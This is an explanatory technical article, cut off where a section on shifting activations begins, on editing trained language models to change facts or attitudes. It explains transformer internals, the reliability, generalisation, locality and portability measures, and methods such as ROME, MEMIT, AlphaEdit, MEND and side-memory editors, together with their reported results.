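# Editing a trained language model to add or remove biases and specialised knowledge

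## What it means to edit a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it, at great expense, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. Editing the model means deliberately changing one limited part of its behaviour afterwards, without repeating that training. The part may be a single fact (who holds an office), an attitude (how warmly the model writes about vaccines), a habit, or a whole field such as virology. People edit models to correct outdated facts, remove private or dangerous information, and reduce prejudice, but the same techniques can also introduce bias.

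### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next.

The *weights* are the model's stored numbers, usually billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes with those weights as it processes a text, so they change with each text.

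Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one layer's work on token $i$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP part. Apply this layer after layer and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of everything added since. This makes editing thinkable in the first place, because a person can alter one term of the sum and leave the others as they are. Later layers then compute from the altered sum, though, so a small change can still spread.

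*Attention* moves information between tokens. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicts the next word at "of", using information that attention has moved there from the tokens of "Space Needle". An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers think MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, and Meng and colleagues found evidence that the middle ones matter most for recalling facts about a subject.

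*Fine-tuning* trains the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, and it can change any of the weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows and $B$ has eight columns, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

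### Why not train the model again?

*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) explains why it makes little sense to correct the training text and retrain a model from scratch for a small change. Someone would have to find every relevant passage in a mass of unsorted text and then pay for the whole training run. The new model would still be only about as accurate on the corrected fact as it is on facts in general, and that accuracy may be low.

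When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the new facts, without limiting how far the weights could move, it learned them well, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to almost zero. A lookup table that overrides the model's answer to a particular question avoids this damage, but it doesn't work when the question is rephrased, as Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) observe in *Editable Neural Networks*.

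The field is recent, and those two papers stand at its start. Sinitsin and colleagues trained image classifiers and translation models so that later corrections would do little harm elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues worked on changing specific facts in language models. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second network to predict the weight change that an edit requires. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) also trained such a network in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could calculate such a change directly. The models in these papers were small by present standards, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, still define a successful edit in much the same terms.

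### Target and scope

An edit has a target, which is the behaviour that should change, and a scope, which is the set of prompts on which it should change. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, use the example of a man named Watts Humphrey. Asked "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the original model answers "Trinity College", and the edit should make it answer "University of Michigan". They write the ideal edited model $f_e$ as

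$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in I \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \in O \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $y_e$ the new answer, $I$ the set of in-scope prompts and $O$ the set of unrelated ones.

The hard part is deciding where $I$ ends. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, put into the scope both rephrasings and questions whose answer follows logically from the edit, and they paid special attention to cases near the boundary. Suppose an edit changes the class of ship to which the USS Lawrence belonged. A true-or-false question that names the old class should then get a new answer. A question about the class of the USS Sumner looks almost identical to the edited one, and its answer should stay put. (The equation is a little too simple for the true-or-false question, where the right reply is "false" and not the name of the new class.)

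An edit doesn't determine its own scope, either. If an edit changes Humphrey's university to Michigan, the model should surely stop listing him among the former students of Trinity College, but it is less clear whether it should also revise its account of who taught him. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they specify it with examples of prompts inside and outside it.

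### Four measures of an edit

Researchers commonly score edits on four measures. The Humphrey edit provides a test prompt for three of them. Mitchell and colleagues used the unrelated question below in their 2021 paper.

| Measure | Test prompt | The edited model passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generalisation | At which university did Watts Humphrey study? | University of Michigan |
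| Locality | What sports team does Messi play for? | whatever the original model answered |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Ann Arbor (before the edit: Dublin) |

Each measure is a share of passes. Let $E$ be the edited prompts, $N$ their paraphrases and $P$ the questions that need an inference from the edit, each paired with its wanted answer $y$, and let $O$ again be the unrelated prompts. Then

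$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in E : f_e(x) = y\}}{\#E} \qquad \text{generalisation} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in N : f_e(x) = y\}}{\#N}$$

$$\text{portability} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in P : f_e(x) = y\}}{\#P} \qquad \text{locality} = \frac{\#\{x \in O : f_e(x) = f(x)\}}{\#O}$$

If an experimenter makes 200 edits and 190 of the edited prompts yield the new answer, reliability is 95%.

Locality is the odd one out, because it compares the edited model with its former self and takes no interest in the truth. If the original model named the wrong team for Messi, the edited model passes by naming the same wrong team. Some papers call this measure specificity, and some check the answer against a reference answer instead, a shortcut that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

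Papers also draw the line between generalisation and portability differently. Mitchell and colleagues (2022) treated an edit's logical consequences as part of its scope, so their score for in-scope prompts can mix the two. Yao and colleagues tested the consequences separately, in a set that also includes questions that refer to the subject by another name and questions that reverse the fact.

An edit can score well on some of the four measures and badly on others, which is why all four are needed. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a set of invented facts. Reliability was 99.9% and generalisation 97.5%, but locality was only 1%, meaning that the model had changed its answer to almost every unrelated question. On another set of facts, they tested Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, which scored 99% for reliability, 95% for generalisation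 and 99% for locality. Yet the edited model correctly answered only 51% of the questions that needed one step of inference. Missing background knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since the experimenters had kept only questions whose second step (here, that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor) the model could already answer.

All these figures come from the easiest kind of test, in which the experimenter makes one edit, scores it, and undoes it before making the next. In *sequential editing*, earlier edits stay in place as new ones are added, which is closer to how people would maintain a model in practice.

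### What "bias" can mean

Records show which university Humphrey attended, but much of what people would like to edit in a language model has no recorded answer. People use the single word "bias" for a good deal of it.

*Social bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people according to a group they belong to. A tester can look for it by giving the model two job applications that differ only in a name or pronoun and comparing its verdicts. *Political slant* is a lean towards one side on contested public questions, and it can occur in a model that treats every group of people alike. Slant is harder to test for because someone first has to decide what a neutral answer would be, and the two sides may disagree on that.

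Habits of conversation are a separate matter again. The best known is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user has said. A sycophantic model need not lean to any side. It may give a conservative a conservative answer and a socialist a socialist one, so an edit that removes political slant could leave the sycophancy exactly where it was. (Engineers also use "bias" for a constant that a layer adds to its result. That sense has nothing to do with the others.)

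Zhu and colleagues named removing unwanted bias as a use for editing in 2020, and Yao and colleagues list personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs among the things an edit can change. Mitchell and colleagues gave an early demonstration of changing an opinion with their 2022 method, SERAC. They gave BlenderBot, a chatbot with only 90 million weights, an edit consisting of a topic (vaccines) and a sentiment (positive). Its replies about vaccines included "i think they're bad. i don't trust them" before the edit and "they're great!" afterwards.

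The scope of that edit is every conversation that touches on vaccines. The four measures still apply in principle, but no single reply is correct, and the tester has to decide which replies are positive enough and which topics are unrelated. Scores for edits to attitudes therefore depend much more on the tester's judgement than scores for edits to facts do.

### Where to intervene, and who can

A person can make such a change in four places, the simplest of which is the prompt. An instruction or corrected fact placed before the user's message changes the model's answers for as long as it stays there. Si, Li and colleagues note in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) that such methods need access only to the model's input.

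An edit can also change the activations, the intermediate states further inside the model. A few lines of added code shift the residual stream along some direction while the model runs, and the original behaviour returns when the code stops. This requires access to those states, so outsiders can do it only with an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and change.

Changing a model's weights makes an edit lasting. An editor can fine-tune the model, use a second network to predict the weight change, or find the layer that seems to store a fact and rewrite it there, an approach called locate-then-edit. The edited model runs at the same speed as before and needs no extra text or code.

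The remaining option is to add a module and leave the original weights unchanged. The module can sit inside the network, like a LoRA addition stored in its own file or the single extra neuron that the T-Patcher method inserts for each mistake. It can also sit outside the network, as in SERAC, which keeps a list of edits in plain text. For each new prompt, a small classifier estimates the probability that the prompt falls within the scope of each edit. If the highest probability is at least one half, a separate small model answers, given both the prompt and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers. SERAC doesn't need access to the original model's weights, so it works even on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

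The developer who trained a model can edit it in all four places. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on someone else's hosted model, controls the prompt and whatever it wraps around the model, which could include a memory like SERAC's. An operator can't edit the activations or weights unless the developer provides access, as some have done by selling fine-tuning as a service. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can edit their copy in all four places. They can also publish the edited model, and anyone who downloads it gets the edit too.

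## Rewriting single facts

ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, set the pattern for locate-then-edit methods. Its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit are based on the same view of how a model stores facts and mostly change the last step, the calculation of the new weights.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". They locate the fact in the model by *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on the same prompt.

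In the clean run the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenters save every activation. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one, noise included, except that at one token and one layer the experimenters put back the saved clean activation and let the computation carry on from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact. The size of the recovery is the activation's *indirect effect*:

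$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, one clean activation}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a Space Needle prompt on which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The average effect is smaller. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 of those points on average, with the largest recovery at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from them.

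MLP layers had the largest effect at the subject's last token, where restoring only their output recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. The experimenters also restored a clean activation while freezing the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the information has to pass through the middle MLP layers to affect the answer. Freezing attention instead produced no such drop.

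From this they drew a hypothesis about how recall works. The middle MLP layers read the subject's name and add what the model knows about the subject to the residual stream, and attention in later layers carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. (The map is blurry. Tracing MLP outputs usually means restoring several neighbouring layers at once, ten of them in the Space Needle example.)

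### The MLP matrix as a memory

ROME edits the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer, here called $W$. Its input vector is the *key* $k$, and its output vector is the *value* $v = Wk$. Under this interpretation, the key encodes the subject and the value encodes what the model recalls about it. $W$ then works like a lookup table, except that the same numbers store all the key-value pairs, so changing the value for one key tends to change the values for similar keys.

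To edit a fact, ROME needs a key, a new value, and a way to write the pair into $W$.

To get the key, the editor runs the model on the subject's name with each of 50 short random texts placed before it, and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the name's last token, so that the key doesn't depend on one particular context.

The value is harder, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris". ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, checks how probable the model now finds "Paris", and adjusts $z$ step by step to make it more probable. All the weights stay frozen during the search. The quantity it minimises is

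$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, the $x_j$ are random texts placed before it, $P_z$ is the model with $z$ in place and $P$ the original model. The second term compares the two models' predictions after $p'$, "The Space Needle is a". It penalises any $z$ that moves the tower to Paris by turning it into something other than a tower.

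### ROME's update

Many matrices send $k$ to the new value $v$. ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing pairs least, in the sense of least squares, and this has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use. No list of these keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimate the keys' covariance $C$ (without subtracting the mean) from a sample of Wikipedia text.

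The update is a column vector times a row vector. The column, $r = v - Wk$, is the change needed in the edited key's output. Multiplying the row by any other key gives the fraction of $r$ added to that key's output. The factor $C^{-1}$ tilts the row away from directions that many existing keys share.

Later summaries often omit $C$ and give the simpler update $r k^\top / k^\top k$. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) does this, then states that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. That is true of the simplified formula, but the original includes $C$ for this purpose.

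To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects ("neighbours") whose answers should not change. An edit passes if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, which is a looser test than producing the new answer. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed on essentially all edited prompts and on 96% of paraphrases. The true answer was more probable than the false one for 75% of neighbours, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also passed on every edited prompt, but the true answer was then more probable for only 40% of neighbours.

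After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and in another text credited him with the first vaccine. The edit affected text well beyond the edited sentence, but the added details were made up. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than texts produced after a constrained form of fine-tuning.

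ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the second sentence uses a different key.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits accumulates. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times, using true facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 21% of the edited questions, down from 26% before the edits, and under 1% of unrelated questions.

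Their replacement, MEMIT, stacks all the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and all the needed changes into a matrix $R$, and solves for them together:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the matrix to add to $W$. $C_0$ is again the covariance of existing keys, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on the new facts if that avoids a larger one on the old.

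MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The gradient search finds the change needed in the residual stream at layer 8. MEMIT first edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of that change. It then reruns the model, because the edit affects every later layer, and edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of what is still missing. It continues up to layer 8, which produces the remainder. After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J answered 97% of the edited questions and 90% of their paraphrases correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 27%.

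The term $K_1K_1^\top$ in the formula keeps new edits from interfering with each other, and an experiment with translations shows how important this is. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, made the same 700 edits in 12 languages on Llama-3.1-8B. When they calculated a MEMIT update for each language separately and added the twelve together, the model scored zero in every language. When each calculation took account of the keys from all twelve languages, the score for English was 66% (an average over reliability, generalisation, locality and portability). Presumably the translations of a prompt produce similar keys, so each of the twelve separate updates makes the whole correction and their sum is far too large.

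### AlphaEdit and the null space

MEMIT balances preserving old facts against storing new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only updates that leave old facts unchanged. The update $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys to protect. Each row of $\Delta$ must therefore lie in what they call the *null space*, the set of vectors orthogonal to every protected key.

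To find that space, they take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, compute $K_0K_0^\top$ and split it into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use it. Let $\hat U$ hold the directions with eigenvalues of zero. Then $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ is a matrix that projects any vector onto the null space, and the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P \,(I + M P)^{-1}, \qquad M = K_1 K_1^\top + K_p K_p^\top$$

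$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits so that later edits don't overwrite them, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates. In real models hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The guarantee that old facts stay the same is therefore only approximate for the sampled keys, and it doesn't cover other keys.

A toy memory with two-dimensional vectors illustrates the consequences. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so every key recalls itself. The edit should make the key $k = (1, 0)$ recall $(0, 1)$, so the output for $k$ must change by $r = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. The model also holds a fact with key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which the edit should preserve, and another with key $(0, 1)$, which was left off the protected list.

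The plain update (ROME without $C$) has the row $(1, 0)$:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row times the preserved key is 0.6, so that key's output receives 0.6 of the change and moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the row, so its output does not change.

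The null-space update needs a row that gives 1 when multiplied by $k$ and 0 when multiplied by the preserved key. The only such row is $(1, -0.75)$, since $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the preserved fact is safe, but the key $(0, 1)$ receives $-0.75$ of the change and its output moves to $(0.75, 0.25)$. (This leaves out the penalty $I$. With it, and with keys this short, the edited key would get only 39% of the change it needs.)

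ROME's actual formula, with $C$ calculated from the two other keys, gives the row $(1, -0.29)$, and both facts move a little.

| Update | Row vector | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Plain rank-one | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| Null-space | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) |
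| ROME, with $C$ | (1, −0.29) | (0, 1) | (0.23, 1.17) | (0.29, 0.71) |

ROME moves the two other outputs least, with a total squared movement of 0.44, against 0.72 for the plain update and 1.13 for the null-space update. The null-space update disturbs the fact on the protected list least of the three, but it disturbs the unlisted fact most. If both facts had been on the list, no direction would have remained and the edit would have been impossible. A real MLP layer has thousands of dimensions, so there is much more room, but every edit takes up some of it.

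### How well AlphaEdit holds up

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in sequential batches. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99% of the edited prompts, compared with 66% for MEMIT and 64% for ROME. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit run in 2026 with the published code, got nearly the same scores, and then continued to 10,000 edits.

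| Llama3-8B on CounterFact | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (edited prompts) | 8% | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| Generalisation (paraphrases) | 11% | 93% | 50% | 61% |
| Specificity (neighbours) | 89% | 69% | 49% | 53% |

Specificity fell from 89% to 69%, even though the method is meant to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. About a fifth of the neighbouring facts flipped while the method was working as intended. Judging by the toy example, this may be because the neighbours' keys resemble the edited keys and need not be among those sampled from Wikipedia.

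In the column for 5,000 edits, every score is about 50%, which is what a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would get, because each score counts how often one of two answers is more probable than the other. Suresh and Hariharan describe AlphaEdit as stable up to 3,000 edits and degrading after about 5,000, but in their own CounterFact results it had already collapsed by 5,000. General skills declined more slowly, with Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Oddly, the CounterFact scores partly recovered at 10,000 edits, and GPT-J's recovery was almost complete (48% efficacy at 5,000 edits, 98% at 10,000). Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

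The edited models also produced incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, where the scores in the table look excellent. Part of the problem came from a suspected bug in the published code for generating text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited models still produced poor text. Either another bug remains or AlphaEdit damages fluency in a way that comparing two probabilities can't detect.

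Results on newer designs were uneven. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B (99.8% efficacy) and on two small Llama 3.2 models, but reached only 45% on Gemma2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP layer, which rescales whatever the edit adds. They also count Phi-3 as a failure, but this is weaker evidence because Phi-3 scored close to chance on the same test before editing.

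Stricter tests reveal more side effects. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) required the exact new answer and measured locality by comparing the edited and unedited models' generated text on out-of-scope prompts. After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 98% for reliability and 33% for locality.

Some of the interference starts before anyone touches the weights. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, write the updates for two edits $a$ and $b$ as $r_a u_a^\top$ and $r_b u_b^\top$, a needed change times a row. The overlap between the two matrices is then

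$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b \rangle = (r_a^\top r_b)(u_a^\top u_b)$$

and it vanishes if the needed changes are at right angles, even when the keys are similar. Since $r$ comes out of the gradient search, they add a penalty to that search which pushes most of $r$'s components towards zero, so that two edits are less likely to use the same ones. This roughly halved the average overlap between needed changes and barely affected how well each one produced its answer. With 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the penalty raised MEMIT's exact-answer rate from 92% to almost 100%. The share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top prediction stayed the same rose from 42% to 70%. That is a large gain for one extra term, though 30% of top predictions still changed.

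### Does locating a fact help?

All of this assumes that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce and using ROME to edit each one at nine layers. If locating a fact helps with editing it, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

Tracing results did not predict edit success. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

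The 94.7% must mostly reflect how poorly edits work at the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. The finding is mainly that nearly any layer will work, rather than that one layer is right. To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, that some happen to, and that an edit at another layer can add enough to the residual stream to override them.

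They also tested whether the connection would appear if the task changed, for example to erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing then explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. The clearest connection was in a contrived task where the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which is nearly what tracing itself measures. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, since it pointed to the subject's last token and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual prompts and two models of at most six billion weights.

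Lee and colleagues note that once someone has traced a type of model, later work reuses the same layers instead of repeating the "locate" step. They themselves edit layers 4 to 8 in both Llama and Qwen.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) gives some support for editing the same layer for every fact. Across three models and five sets of facts, it compares a single "golden" layer with the best layer for each fact, found by trying them all. The golden layer did nearly as well. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, it scored 99.9%, against 100% for the best layer for each fact. The gap was widest on a set of biographies, where the scores on Gemma3-12B were 85% and 93%. Golden layers differed between models but not much between sets of facts, so an editor can find one using a small sample of facts and use it for the rest.

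Trying every layer is slow, so they also propose a shortcut. For each layer $L$ they take the gradient of the loss on the old answer and on the new answer with respect to that layer's weights, multiply the two, and sum over a sample of facts:

$$G^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

On GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way beat layers chosen by causal tracing in nearly every comparison, but the average gain in the combined score was only about 2%. Causal tracing beat picking layers at random.

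Although described as a reply to Hase and colleagues, these results fit fairly well with theirs. On average across many facts, tracing identifies a reasonable region of the network to edit, and the choice of region matters somewhat. For any particular fact, however, knowing where the model stores it is almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

### Editors that learn

MEND, a method by Mitchell and colleagues, edits a fact without needing to know where the model stores it. It starts from the gradient, the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would make. A raw gradient step usually corrects the answer to the one prompt but either misses its paraphrases or changes the answers to unrelated prompts. MEND trains small *editor networks* to turn that gradient into a better update.

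The obstacle is size. If a weight matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a simple linear map from such a gradient to a rank-one update would need two trillion weights, far more than most models have. MEND gets round this with a fact about gradients: for a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is always a rank-one matrix,

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, u^\top$$

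where $u$ is the vector that entered the layer and $\delta$ describes how the loss would change with the layer's output. (For a longer text, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token.) The editor network therefore needs only $u$ and $\delta$, 20,000 numbers in this example. It returns altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edited matrix is $W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$, with a learned step size $\alpha$. At the start of training the editor network returns its input unchanged, so MEND begins as plain fine-tuning and improves from there.

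Each training step takes a practice edit, a paraphrase $x'$ of it with the wanted answer $y'$, and an unrelated prompt $x_{\text{loc}}$. MEND makes the edit, giving new weights $\tilde W$, and scores the result:

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = -0.1\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term is small if the edit carries over to the paraphrase, and the second is small if the model's predictions for the unrelated prompt stay the same. Training adjusts only the editor networks, not the language model. It takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than ten billion weights. Each edit is then a single quick step.

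The approach is useful in practice because the training examples define what counts as a good edit, so someone who wants a different kind of edit can supply other examples and another loss. BiasEdit, a method for reducing stereotypes, trains editor networks in this way.

But the editor learns the boundaries of an edit only from its training examples. If the negative examples are random, unrelated prompts, the editor isn't trained to leave closely related facts unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues show an edit that corrects a small model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but the edited model also gives his name for the vice president.

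MEND also performs poorly when it makes many edits. In the 10,000-edit test on GPT-J by Meng and colleagues, it got 19% of the edited questions right, which was worse than the unedited model. Fang and colleagues found that it scored less than 1% on zsRE after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama3-8B. The second result is probably because the editor networks learned to correct the gradients of the original model, and each batch of edits makes the model less like the original.

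### Side memories

Every method described so far writes new facts into weights that other facts also use. Li and colleagues separate the write problem, deciding what change to make, from the address problem, deciding which prompts should receive it. In ROME the row vector serves as the address. It is calculated from the key and the covariance, and the edit's scope is a by-product of that calculation, because the vector is not trained to tell a paraphrase from a similar question about something else.

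Side memories leave the original weights unchanged. They store each edit separately and check every new prompt against the stored edits.

| Method | What it stores | How it decides that a prompt is in scope |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The edits as text, plus a small second model | A trained classifier compares the prompt with each stored edit |
| GRACE | Pairs of an activation (the key) and a replacement activation (the value) | The prompt's activation at one layer lies within a set distance of a stored key |
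| WISE | An edited copy of one MLP matrix | The copy and the original respond differently enough to the prompt |
| Retrieval | Facts or documents as text, outside the model | A search ranks stored texts by similarity to the prompt |

SERAC's classifier takes text as input, so it can learn from examples to recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. The quality of those examples limits its accuracy. The largest test in the SERAC paper had 75 edits.

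When the model makes a mistake, GRACE saves the activation that the prompt produced at a chosen layer and uses gradient descent to find a replacement that leads to the right answer. If a later prompt's activation falls within a set radius of a saved one, GRACE substitutes the replacement, and the layers above compute from it. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. Paraphrases can produce activations that are far apart, and widening the radius to catch them also lets in unrelated prompts. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, GRACE rarely affected unrelated prompts, with locality of 97% or higher, but it gave the new answer to fewer than 9% of rephrased prompts, and to 0.3% on CounterFact.

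WISE copies the second matrix of one MLP layer and trains the edits into the copy. For each prompt, it measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. Training makes that difference large for edited prompts and small for others, so WISE can use a threshold to choose between the matrices. Because the copy holds many edits in the same weights, they can interfere much as they do in ROME. When Chen and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once, WISE gave the exact new answer on only 5% of CounterFact prompts with GPT-2 XL and 6.5% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also found that methods of this family are sensitive to their settings, so another configuration might do better.

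Retrieval finds the relevant text and puts it in the prompt, where the model has to use it. It stores no activations or weights. Chen and colleagues don't count this as editing, but the distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants current answers. Removing an edit is also simplest with retrieval, since it means deleting a line of text.

All of these methods need machinery beside the model, and the store grows with every edit. Li and colleagues tried to keep the explicit address but build it into the network. Their method, ALOE, adds to one MLP layer a trained address and a change for each edit. A gate between 0 and 1 opens when the activation matches the address:

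$$F(h) = Wh + U g(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering $W$, the columns of $U$ are the changes, and $g(h)$ lists how far each gate opens. The positive examples for training the addresses are paraphrases, and the negatives include questions about the same subject with a different relation, a kind of near miss that MEND's training lacked. On three models of seven to eight billion weights and up to 1,301 edits, reliability was at least 95% and locality at least 98%, but generalisation was only 22% to 47%. After the 839 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording of an edit but only 0.06 for a rephrasing, so most rephrased questions did not trigger the edit.

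## Shifting activations along a direction

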